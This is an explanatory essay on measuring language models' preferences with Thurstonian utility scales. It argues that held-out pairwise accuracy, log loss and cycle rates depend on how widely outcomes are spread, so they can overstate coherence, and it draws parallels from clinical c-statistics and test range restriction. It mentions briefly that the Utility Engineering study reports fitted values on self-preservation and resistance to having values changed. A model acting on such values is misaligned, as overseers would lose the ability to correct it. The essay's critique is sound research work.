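# Why held-out pairwise prediction accuracy can overstate preference coherence

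## What is measured when a utility model predicts a language model's choices?

Since early 2025, some researchers have treated large language models' answers about which of two events is preferable as evidence about values. They describe two states of the world to a model, ask which one it prefers, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. Then they fit a utility scale, which gives each state a number so that the model tends to choose the state with the higher number. They test the scale on pairs they left out of the fitting. The held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model chose the state with the higher number. Researchers usually take a high accuracy to mean that the model's preferences are coherent, meaning that its choices fit one stable ordering without contradictions.

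*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) established the usual method for this work. The group, from the Center for AI Safety, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, posted the paper in February 2025 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS later that year. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but papers from 2026 still use the method with small changes.

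### Preference, coherence and utility

In this literature, saying that a model prefers x to y means only that it picks x over y when asked, or picks x more often than not when asked repeatedly. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. Here x and y are outcomes, which are short descriptions of a state of the world.

Here, x ≻ y means that an agent prefers x to y, and x ~ y means that it is indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues call a set of preferences coherent if it is complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two distinct outcomes, x ≻ y, y ≻ x, or x ~ y. Transitivity requires that if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x violates transitivity and is called a preference cycle.

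Coherent preferences matter here because they are the ones that numbers can represent. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. If the list of outcomes is finite and the relation "at least as good as" (preference or indifference) is complete and transitive, we can let U(x) be the number of outcomes on the list that x is at least as good as. If x ≻ y, the count for x includes every outcome in the count for y, plus x itself, so U(x) > U(y). If x ~ y, the two counts are equal. For an agent that ranks a gift of $500,000 above a gift of $10, and the $10 above an asteroid strike, the three outcomes get utilities 3, 2 and 1. No utility function can represent a cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, because it would need U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x).

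The paper states transitivity only for strict preference, but constructing a utility function requires slightly more. Suppose an agent is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but prefers x to z. These preferences contain no cycle, so counting cycles would not reveal a problem. Yet no utility function fits them, because the two indifferences require x, y and z to have the same utility.

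Only the order of the numbers 3, 2 and 1 matters, so 100, 7 and −4 would work equally well. A scale with meaningful distances requires more information than which option is preferred in each pair. *Utility Engineering* gets that information from how often the model picks each option.

### The procedure, step by step

The experiment starts from a list of 500 outcomes. The examples Mazeika and colleagues give range from trivial to catastrophic: "You receive $10", "You receive a kayak", "You receive $500,000", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", "A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan", and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation".

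Each question forces the model to choose between two of these outcomes. The prompt begins, "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world ..." The outcomes follow, labeled Option A and Option B, and the last line is "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." The prompt has no option for indifference and no description of the rest of the world. Mazeika and colleagues list this missing baseline among their limitations. For instance, a model that already assumes cancer has been cured may put a low value on the news that it has.

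A single answer is noisy, so the researchers sample ten answers with x as Option A and ten with y as Option A. They use temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unaltered. They then record how often the model chooses each option, so if it picks the kayak in 15 of 20 answers, the pair goes into the data as 0.75. Because the two orders are pooled, a model that always answers "A" looks evenly split, and the researchers defend interpreting this as indifference.

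With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each one twenty times would take about 2.5 million queries. Mazeika and colleagues instead ask about 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, a number they get from the rule of thumb 2N log₂N for N outcomes. They start with a random set in which every outcome appears in two pairs, and fit a rough utility scale. They then add pairs in batches of 500, refitting the scale after each batch. For each batch they look for pairs they haven't yet asked about whose fitted utilities are close together (the closest tenth of the candidates) and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far (the lowest fifth). If too few pairs qualify, they relax these limits, and fill any remaining places with random pairs. By the end, an average outcome has appeared in about 36 pairs. They report that this method gives higher accuracy than random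 selection for the same number of queries, which is plausible because a model's choice between outcomes with very different utilities is easy to predict, so asking about it adds little information.

The fit itself uses a Thurstonian utility model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work on comparative judgment in the 1920s. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw, made afresh each time, from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model "picks" whichever outcome has the higher draw. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², and the probability that x wins is

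P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Fitting means adjusting the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed frequencies.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the fit gives "You receive $500,000" a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and "You receive $10" a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 1.6 and the combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the predicted probability that the model picks the $500,000 is Φ(1.6), or about 94.5%. If the kayak has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, its mean is only 0.2 higher than that of the $10. The combined noise is again 1, so the predicted probability that the model picks the kayak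 over the $10 is Φ(0.2), or about 58%.

The formula depends only on the gap between two outcomes' means, measured in units of their combined noise. The predictions therefore don't change if the same amount is added to every mean, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive factor. Because the formula depends on this gap, the spread of the outcomes affects every score based on it.

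In the last step, the researchers draw further pairs at random, keep them out of the fitting, and compare the scale's predictions with the model's answers. Only the pairing is held out. Both outcomes have usually appeared in dozens of other comparisons, so the scale already has a value for each. The test measures whether those values also predict the model's choice in a pair that wasn't used in the fit. This is a sensible test of preferences, because if the model reliably prefers x to w and w to y, transitivity requires it to prefer x to y. However, the fitting pairs lean towards close calls, while the test pairs are drawn at random from the whole list.

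### Accuracy, log loss and cycles

People use several numbers to describe how well the choices fit a scale, and they respond to different things.

Held-out accuracy compares hard labels. The researchers reduce the model's twenty answers to a winner, take the outcome with the higher mean as the predicted winner, and count how often the two match, ignoring the size of the margin. In the example above, the scale predicts that the model will choose the $500,000 with 94.5% probability. That prediction counts as correct whether the model picks the $500,000 in 19 of 20 answers or in only 11, although 11 of 20 is far below the predicted rate.

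Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, keeps the margins. For a pair with observed frequency q and predicted probability p it equals

−[ q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) ]

and lower is better. With 19 picks out of 20 the loss on the $500,000 pair is 0.20. With 11 out of 20 it is 1.34, nearly twice the 0.69 that a forecaster would score by answering "50%" to everything. The two measures can also part ways in the other direction. Suppose the model picks the kayak over the $10 in 9 of 20 answers, where the scale predicted 58%. Accuracy records a miss. The log loss is 0.72, close to the lowest value that any forecast could reach on that pair, because a pair on which the model itself is nearly split has a high floor.

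The rate of preference cycles can be measured without fitting a utility scale. One samples three outcomes, looks at the three pairwise choices, and checks whether they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so an agent that settled every pair by an independent coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triads. Cycles limit accuracy because any ranking must get at least one pair wrong in each. But a wrong prediction doesn't imply a cycle, since the scale can also miss a pair that belongs to no cycle, either because the fit is slightly off or because the model was close to evenly split.

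Mazeika and colleagues changed their headline measure between versions. The main chart in the February 2025 version plots the cross-entropy (log loss) of the fit against model capability. The conference version's chart has the same title, "Coherent Preferences Emerge With Scale", but plots accuracy instead. They describe accuracy there as a goodness-of-fit metric, which is only loosely true. Strictly, goodness of fit is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed ones, which log loss measures.

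### What the study reported

The conference version covers 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. The researchers use each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, as a stand-in for scale. They also report each model's average confidence, which is the share of answers that went to the favoured option in a pair, averaged over pairs. This measure of decisiveness runs from 50% if the answers split evenly on every pair to 100% if they are unanimous.

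Mazeika and colleagues give all the figures in words for one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, alongside the figures for a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" at random.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Correlation with MMLU across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.756 |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.873 |
| Log₁₀ of cycle probability | −1.61 | −0.484 | −0.787 |

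Accuracies for the other models appear only as points on a chart whose axis runs from 65% to 100%. A utility scale tends to predict choices better for models with higher MMLU scores, which also tend to be more decisive and produce fewer cycles.

The random respondent's confidence of 58.7% is about the lowest the measure can give on average with twenty samples, since twenty fair coin flips land 58.8% on the more frequent side on average. It therefore doesn't indicate weak preferences. The cycle figures are harder to explain. Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle drops "below 1% for the largest LLMs", but the −1.61 for GPT-4o, which is among the most capable models in the set, corresponds to about 2.5%. The random respondent's −0.484 corresponds to 33%, where coin flips should give 25%. Their estimate is probably not a plain count of cyclic triads. Cycles are rare in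 the capable models either way, which matters more than the exact rate.

The paper's treatment of completeness is more questionable. It takes rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but its own definition allows indifference, so a model that splits evenly between a kayak and a cloud storage account does not violate completeness. Confidence measures how firmly a model answers. The paper partly concedes this when it adds that confident preferences could still be "merely random arrangements", and it uses the cycle rate and the utility fit to rule that out.

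*Utility Engineering* claims to establish for the first time that language models "have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense", rather than merely parroting biases in their training data. It offers three further pieces of evidence. Linear probes (simple predictors that read a model's internal activations) recover the fitted utilities of individual outcomes poorly in small models, but nearly as well as the direct fit in large ones. As models grow, the utilities of gambles come closer to the probability-weighted average utility of their prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models name their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

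The paper's most quotable finding, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, is calculated from fitted utilities. So are its results on political values, self-preservation and resistance to having values changed. If those utilities were only a rough summary of inconsistent choices, these results would be less reliable than they look.

The argument for taking accuracy as evidence of coherence is statistical. Mazeika and colleagues point out that random choices over a large set of outcomes are extremely unlikely to be approximately transitive, so a utility model would fit them poorly. The random respondent's score of 50.3% supports this. It seems right that a model choosing at random could not score 92.0%, and this rules out the crudest version of the parroting view, on which the answers have no overall structure. But a model could have firm, orderly preferences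 about asteroids and large sums of money, and haphazard ones about kayaks, chores and cloud storage. Such a model would also score well above 50%, and the comparison with random answers does not show how far above.

### Later studies that use the measure

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the same procedure specifically to measure preference coherence, with a bank of 500 concepts and 12,500 adaptively chosen comparisons. It fixes σ at 1 for every item, so the formula reduces to Φ((μx − μy)/√2) and each item has one parameter instead of two.

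*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) follows the original more closely and holds out 5% of all pairs, or 459 to 701 per domain. All 28 combinations of model and domain pass a threshold of 85% held-out accuracy. The paper uses this threshold only as a sanity check before the main experiment, and separately tests whether the scale ranks saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

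*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) examines which ideas about teaching are built into GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. A panel of experts first helped to settle on 48 pedagogical principles through a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements over several rounds and see the group's ratings in between. Autenrieth then wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that embodies it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. By design, many pairs drawn from these 144 scenarios have an obviously better option. The scenario with the highest fitted utility (+6.62) describes an AI tutor that adapts automatically to a visual impairment, and the one with the lowest (−9.65) describes an AI tutor that portrays Western culture as superior.

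With only 144 scenarios, Autenrieth could test all 10,296 pairs instead of a selection. GPT-5.1 was given each pair in German ten times, five in each order, at temperature 1.0, and Autenrieth fitted the same Thurstonian model to its choices. The fitted utilities match GPT-5.1's choice in 9,554 pairs, or 92.79%. Of 10,000 random triplets, 22 were cyclic. Autenrieth describes the accuracy as "a coherence measure" and concludes from the two figures that GPT-5.1 has a highly coherent value system in this domain.

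Autenrieth fitted the scale to all 10,296 pairs and scored it on the same pairs, and the paper describes no separate test set. The 92.79% therefore measures how well a scale can summarise the answers it was fitted to, whereas the 92.0% for GPT-4o comes from held-out pairs. Because these are different quantities, their closeness means little. Scoring on the fitted pairs probably inflated the 92.79% only slightly, since 288 parameters leave little room to overfit 10,296 pairs.

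In 1,018 pairs GPT-5.1 split its ten answers five to five, so there was no winner to predict. The scale missed only 742 pairs, so the scoring rule must have counted at least 276 of the ties as correct. If the rule assigns every tie to one side, about half of the ties would count as misses, some 500 of the 742, and the scale would have done much better on the pairs where the model favoured one option. (A table in the paper puts the share of pairs that depart from an even split at 82.1%, but the count of ties implies 90.1%.) The headline accuracy may well understate how closely the choices follow a single ordering here. In other cases it could just as easily overstate it, because the percentage of correctly named winners doesn't show which pairs were predicted correctly or how serious the misses were.

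Autenrieth's conclusion and that of Mazeika and colleagues both depend on the assumption that higher prediction accuracy means more coherent preferences.

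## Why do widely separated outcomes raise accuracy and goodness of fit?

Choosers that are equally coherent by construction can get different accuracy scores. A chooser whose answers come from one fixed utility scale plus noise can score anywhere from just above 50% to almost 100%, depending on how far apart the outcomes lie on that scale compared with the noise.

### The best accuracy anyone could reach

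Suppose a chooser obeys the Thurstonian model exactly. Each outcome has a fixed mean utility, and the noise around that mean has the same standard deviation σ for all outcomes. The means are normally distributed across the list with standard deviation s, so the spread-to-noise ratio is r = s/σ. A forecaster who knows every mean does best by predicting that the chooser will pick the outcome with the higher mean in each pair. The forecaster's accuracy is the probability that a single answer matches this prediction.

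For a random pair x and y, the difference between their means is normal with standard deviation s√2, and the difference between their noise terms is normal with standard deviation σ√2. Dividing both differences by σ√2 changes no choice and gives rZ₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The forecaster predicts x when Z₁ is positive, and the chooser picks x when rZ₁ + Z₂ is positive.

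Now treat Z₁ and Z₂ as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. Two independent standard normals favour no direction, so the point is equally likely to lie at any angle from the origin. If the forecaster names x, the point lies somewhere in the right half of the plane, which spans 180 degrees. The chooser disagrees only if Z₂ < −rZ₁, meaning that the point lies below a line that slopes down from the origin at an angle of arctan(r). They agree over the remaining 90° + arctan(r). The left half is a mirror image, so overall

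best accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(r)/π

The table gives this value and three other quantities for five choosers. The first is the best accuracy against the majority of twenty answers, counting a tie as half right. The second is the share of easy pairs, defined here as those in which the chooser picks the better outcome at least 90% of the time. The third is the share of triads that form a cycle when the chooser answers each of the three pairs once, which equals 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(r²/(2 + 2r²)).

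| r | Best accuracy, single answers | Best accuracy, majority of 20 | Easy pairs | Cycles, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 84% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 91% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 85% | 96% | 52% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 97% | 67% | 3% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% | 80% | 1% |

The Thurstonian model is exactly true of all five choosers, so one utility scale describes them equally well and no other model could predict their choices better. But the chooser in the first row looks much less orderly than the one in the last, with lower accuracy and more cycles.

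A researcher can raise r by writing a more varied list of outcomes, even if the chooser's noise, σ, stays the same. A lower σ also raises r, and it seems fair to count that as greater coherence, since a chooser that often reverses its answer is hard to credit with a firm preference.

The third column is comparable to the accuracy in *Utility Engineering*, which scores its scale against the model's more frequent answer on each pair. The paper's figure for average confidence gives a rough estimate of r. On any pair, the best forecast of a single answer is right as often as the model picks its favoured option, so average confidence equals the best single-answer accuracy, apart from a small upward bias from sampling only twenty answers. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% therefore corresponds to an r of about 3. Its cycle rate of about 2.5% would fit the same value, if the two rates are comparable.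 A perfectly Thurstonian chooser with this r would score about 97% against majority labels, if the confidence and accuracy averages cover similar pairs. GPT-4o scored 92.0%. The five-point gap could come from errors in the fitted scale, from ties, or from choices that follow no single scale, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

An accuracy threshold is also partly a threshold for r, so it can pass some choosers and fail others that are equally coherent. With single answers, the 85% threshold in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* would narrowly pass a chooser with r = 2 and fail one with r = 1. With majority labels, it would comfortably pass the chooser with r = 1 and narrowly fail one with r = 0.5.

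### Larger gaps or less noise

A high r can mean that the chooser's values lie far apart or that its answers contain little noise. No number of choices can distinguish these cases, because doubling or halving every mean and standard deviation together leaves the Thurstonian predictions unchanged. For example, a chooser whose means have a standard deviation of 2 and whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 behaves exactly like one whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.5.

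Several recent papers prove versions of this result. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to decisions by language models, uses a model with a sensitivity parameter α, where a higher α means that choices follow utilities more closely. Its scale invariance theorem shows that multiplying all utilities by a positive number has the same effect on choices as multiplying α by that number. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) uses a model in which a set of weights determines the utilities and a parameter σ determines how random the choices are. It shows that multiplying the weights and σ by the same factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. As σ approaches zero, the option with the higher utility is always chosen, and as σ grows, every choice approaches a coin flip. *Nested logit* (2026) explains that even in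 models that sort options into nests of similar alternatives, the analyst must fix exactly one scale factor, however many levels the nests have.

These models mostly use logistic noise instead of Thurstone's normal noise, but that makes little difference here. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) treats both as members of one family and mentions folklore among statisticians that different paired-comparison models predict about equally well.

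The data don't determine the scale of the utilities, so researchers fix it by convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, for example, sets σ to 1. Under that convention, a model whose choice probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 gets fitted utilities that are further apart, so a wide spread of fitted means is no evidence that the model cares more strongly about anything. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate σ for each outcome, so their data can show that one outcome gets noisier answers than another, but the data still don't determine the overall scale.

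### Log loss has the same problem

Log loss is also affected, even though it takes account of probabilities, because its lowest achievable value rises as the chooser's answers become more random. Goodness of fit therefore depends partly on how random the answers are, whereas Mazeika and colleagues write that the Thurstonian model's goodness of fit "reflects how coherent the underlying preferences are in practice".

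Suppose a chooser picks the better outcome with probability 0.9 in every pair, and the model predicts exactly 0.9. The expected log loss is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325

For another chooser the true probability is 0.6 in every pair, and the model predicts exactly 0.6. Now the loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

Neither model contains any error, but the second loss is more than twice the first and only slightly below the 0.693 loss of a constant 50% forecast.

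Many researchers convert log loss into McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's loss to the loss of a baseline forecast. With the 50% forecast as the baseline, the first model gets 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53 and the second gets 1 − 0.673/0.693 = 0.03. The second model describes the chooser perfectly, and its value is low because the chooser is close to indifferent. A reader used to R² values would probably take 0.03 to mean that the model explains almost nothing.

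The choosers in the table above show the same pattern. At r = 1, the choice probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the average log loss is exactly 0.5. Numerical integration gives 0.625 for r = 0.5, 0.320 for r = 2, 0.227 for r = 3 and 0.141 for r = 5. The corresponding pseudo-R² is 0.10 for r = 0.5, 0.28 for r = 1, 0.54 for r = 2, 0.67 for r = 3 and 0.80 for r = 5. So when Mazeika and colleagues switched from log loss to accuracy in their headline chart, they replaced one measure that depends on spread with another.

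### Adding a catastrophe and a windfall

Four modest gifts can illustrate the effect: $10, a cloud storage account, a kayak and a popular domain name. Their invented mean utilities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with a combined noise of 1 for every pair. The chooser picks the better gift about 60% of the time when the two are one step apart, 69% when they are two steps apart, and 77% when the choice is between the $10 and the domain name. The best possible prediction accuracy over all six pairs is 66%.

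Adding an asteroid strike with a mean utility of −5 and a $500,000 gift with a mean utility of 5 creates nine new pairs, in each of which the chooser almost never errs.

| Pairs | Number | Best accuracy | Log loss | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four gifts only | 6 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Pairs with the asteroid or the $500,000 | 9 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 | over 0.99 |
| All six outcomes | 15 | 86% | 0.25 | 0.64 |

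Overall accuracy rises by 20 points, although the chooser is the same and its choices between the kayak and the domain name are as hard to predict as before. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that this chooser has firm views about small gifts.

Fixing the ends of the scale doesn't help. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1, so that α has a definite value. If we do the same here, the four gifts alone span 0.75 units of noise and the full list spans 10, so adding two items to the list raises the chooser's estimated sensitivity more than thirteenfold. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* warns more generally that even after normalising the utilities, we can interpret σ only relative to that normalisation.

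The arctan formula assumes normally distributed means, so it is less reliable for this example. The six means have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so r is about 4.1 and the formula predicts 92%, which is six points too high. Two extreme outcomes account for nearly all of the standard deviation but appear in only nine of the fifteen pairs. The table is therefore only a rough guide for a real list with outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids.

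Studies often include easy pairs by design. In Autenrieth's study, 6,912 of the 10,296 pairs, or 67%, compare scenarios of two different kinds, such as one that embodies a teaching principle and one that contradicts a principle. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* goes further in its main experiment by pairing an outcome from the top third of each model's fitted ranking with one from the bottom third. This suits an experiment that needs a clear contrast between two rewards, but it would be a poor way to measure how predictable the preferences are, because the best possible accuracy in predicting a chooser with r = 1 is 75% on random pairs and a little over 91% on pairs chosen this way.

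### The same effect in medicine

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. A clinical prediction model estimates each patient's risk of an event, such as death within 30 days. Researchers often test it by pairing every patient who had the event with every patient who did not. The concordance statistic, or c-statistic, is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event. Like pairwise accuracy, it is 0.5 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

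Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for it. Suppose a model uses a single measurement, which is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ among the patients with the event and among those without it. Let β be the increase in the log-odds of the event for each unit of the measurement. Then

c = Φ(σβ/√2)

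The coefficient β describes how the measurement relates to the disease, and σ describes how much the patients differ from each other. In three groups of patients with β = 1, the measurement is equally informative about the disease, but the c-statistic is 0.64 when σ is 0.5, 0.76 when σ is 1 and 0.92 when σ is 2.

Austin and Steyerberg tested the formula on 9,298 heart attack patients admitted to hospitals in Ontario. For a model with about 33 patient characteristics, the formula predicted a c-statistic of 0.855, and the actual value was 0.853. For a model that used only age, it predicted 0.790, and the actual value was 0.759. A version of the formula that allows for different variances in the two groups predicted 0.760 for the age-only model. They conclude that the same model should have a higher c-statistic in a more varied population.

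A wider spread can also hide a real fault in a model. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a predictor with a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 3, which gave a median c-statistic of 0.92. When they reduced only the standard deviation, to 0.75, the c-statistic fell to 0.88, although the model was still correct. When they instead raised the standard deviation to 1.5 and weakened the true coefficient to 2, the c-statistic stayed at 0.92, because 1.5 × 2 equals 1 × 3. The model now overstated the predictor's effect by half, but the c-statistic alone didn't reveal this. If the true coefficient had still been 3, the c-statistic would have been 0.96.

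The same group found both effects in data on traumatic brain injury. They developed a model of six-month mortality on one trial, where its c-statistic was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other datasets, where it ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. In one of these it dropped to 0.68, but even a fully correct model would have been expected to reach only 0.69 there because the patients were more alike. In most of the others, wrong coefficients contributed substantially to the change. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*, Pennells and colleagues found in work on heart disease that the c-statistic of one model rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages.

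### Range restriction in testing

Psychologists see the reverse effect when they study admission tests. A university can compare test scores with later grades only for the applicants it admitted, whose scores are similar because it selected them for high ones. This range restriction lowers the correlation between scores and grades. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it orders the people who passed it.

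The standard formula for direct selection on the test says how much the correlation falls. If ρ is the correlation among all applicants and u is the standard deviation of the scores among admitted applicants divided by that among all applicants, then the correlation among the admitted is

uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

When selection halves the spread, a correlation of 0.50 drops to 0.28. Paired choices show a similar effect. In the derivation of the arctan formula, the correlation between the true difference in means and the noisy difference that decides the choice is r/√(1 + r²). If r is 2, halving the spread of the outcomes lowers r to 1, which reduces the correlation from 0.89 to 0.71 and the best possible accuracy from 85% to 75%.

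Corrections for range restriction can be large. *Predictive validities* (2009) cites a report on the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, in which correction raised one correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 and another from 0.25 to 0.50. The paper objects to such corrections, arguing that a test which predicts poorly in the sample where researchers tried it will probably predict poorly among applicants too, and that the corrected figures make the test look more useful for real decisions than it is. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017), by contrast, recommends looking for efforts to correct the figures. In its simulations, the correlations depended as much on the selection process as on any causal relation.

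Part of this dispute is about which group of people the correlation should describe. Utility scales raise the same difficulty about which pairs of outcomes the accuracy should describe. The claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life compares fairly similar outcomes, so it should be judged by prediction accuracy on similar outcomes. Average accuracy over pairs that include asteroids and kayaks is weak evidence of accuracy on similar outcomes.

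Range restriction also affects the checks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on the stability of their utilities. They translated the questions into seven languages, varied the wording, spelling and option labels, and found high correlations between the utilities from each version. Random utilities, included for comparison, did not correlate with the rest. But the correlation over a whole list can be high even when a model's ranking of similar outcomes changes completely. Suppose a translation reverses the order of the four gifts in the example above and leaves the asteroid and the $500,000 where they were. The correlation between the two sets of six utilities is still 0.99. There is no sign that this happened to GPT-4o, but a correlation over the full list is a weak test for it.

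### A language model's accuracy by size of gap

In October 2026, Wijaya, Lo and colleagues measured how a current language model's accuracy changes with the gap between two items. *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* presents their method for deciding which candidate molecules to test in the laboratory. In one experiment, they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 which of two molecules has the higher value of a property. The properties were solubility, inhibition of an enzyme family called CYP, and activity at the dopamine D2 receptor. They sorted the pairs by the true difference between the two molecules divided by the standard deviation of that property in the dataset.

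Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as chance on pairs of molecules with similar values. Its accuracy generally rose with the gap between the values and reached 65% to 66% for the largest gaps. The trend appeared in all three datasets. Accuracy may be higher on random pairs, because the method mainly gives the language model pairs that rankers using less compute leave uncertain.

Wijaya and colleagues scored each answer against a laboratory measurement, so the result concerns the model's knowledge of chemistry rather than its preferences. Some of its errors about which molecule dissolves better probably come from ignorance and would persist if one asked again, whereas no measurement can show that a preference for the kayak is wrong. The study does confirm that a single accuracy figure for a language model's pairwise judgments depends on how far apart the items in the test pairs are. A large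 gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though, since the model answered incorrectly about a third of the time even on the most widely separated molecules.

The pattern is less consistent in *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which reports the accuracy of pairwise comparisons at four levels of difference in quality. Accuracy was 55.1% for a gap of 1, 63.5% for 2, 64.4% for 3 and 56.2% for 4. The paper suggests that the judging model discriminates best at a gap of 2. Chance is a simpler explanation for the drop at a gap of 4, as only 53 pairs had that gap, compared with 288 for a gap of 1. With three comparisons per pair, the standard error of the 56.2% figure is between about 4 and 7 percentage points, depending on how often the model repeats its answer for a pair.

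## How disordered can a set of preferences be and still be predicted well?

The arctan formula shows that noise can make perfectly coherent preferences hard to predict. Preferences can also be predictable despite being partly disordered: if a chooser follows no order in a fifth of all pairs, a utility scale will still predict about 90% of its choices.

### Five tiers of outcomes

Suppose a chooser sorts the 500 outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list into five tiers of 100, with the asteroid strike in the bottom tier and the $500,000 in the top one. It always picks an outcome from a higher tier over one from a lower tier. For each pair within a tier, it flips a coin once and gives the same answer every time after that. It may therefore always pick the kayak over the cloud storage account, the cloud storage account over the domain name, and the domain name over the kayak.

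Each tier contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. So 24,750 of the 124,750 pairs, or 19.8%, lie inside a tier, and the other 80.2% compare outcomes from different tiers.

A fitted scale should get nearly all the pairs from different tiers right. Raising every outcome in the higher tiers by the same amount makes the chooser's picks between tiers more probable under the Thurstonian model and leaves the probabilities inside each tier unchanged. The fit therefore keeps pushing the tiers apart until they no longer overlap, although a fit that stops early may leave a few outcomes on the wrong side of a border. Inside a tier, every choice is a separate coin flip, so the pairs in the fitting data carry no information about the held-out ones. Any scale gets half of those right on average. The expected held-out accuracy is

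0.802 + 0.198/2 = 90.1%

With k equal tiers, the accuracy is about 1 − 1/(2k). The table also gives the share of triads that form a cycle.

| Tiers | Pairs inside a tier | Held-out accuracy | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 49.9% | 75.1% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 90.1% | 0.98% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 95.1% | 0.24% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 97.6% | 0.06% |

GPT-4o's 92.0% is about what a chooser with six tiers would score. The figure is therefore compatible with a complete lack of order among outcomes of roughly similar value, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o has six tiers, or any tiers.

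### Why cycles stay rare

The cycle rate doesn't expose this chooser, even though a sixth or more of its pairs can belong to circular preferences. In a cycle, each of the three outcomes must win once and lose once. An outcome from a higher tier than the other two wins twice, and one from a lower tier loses twice, so only triads with all three outcomes in the same tier can form a cycle.

Of the 20,708,500 triads in the full list, only 3.9% fall within a single tier (161,700 in each of the five). Choices within a tier are coin flips, so a quarter of these triads are cyclic, and the overall cycle rate is just under 1%. As the number of tiers k grows, the cycle rate falls roughly as 1/(4k²), faster than the error rate, which falls roughly as 1/(2k). A low cycle rate therefore looks more reassuring than a high accuracy, even though it rests on the same easy comparisons between tiers.

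Mazeika and colleagues work with probabilities instead of single choices. If the three answers are independent, the natural formula for a triad is

P(cycle) = p(x ≻ y) p(y ≻ z) p(z ≻ x) + p(y ≻ x) p(z ≻ y) p(x ≻ z)

The tier chooser never varies its answers, so each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, and their average over all triads is the share of triads that are cyclic. That share is 0.98% (log₁₀ = −2.01), compared with 2.5% (log₁₀ = −1.61) for GPT-4o. By this measure, a chooser with no order in a fifth of its pairs looks more transitive than GPT-4o, and it would also fit the paper's description of the largest models, "below 1%". The comparison is rough, because the published figure for random answers is 33%, while this formula gives 25%. But if the paper's estimate inflated the tier chooser's rate by the same factor, it would still be only 1.3%, about half of GPT-4o's.

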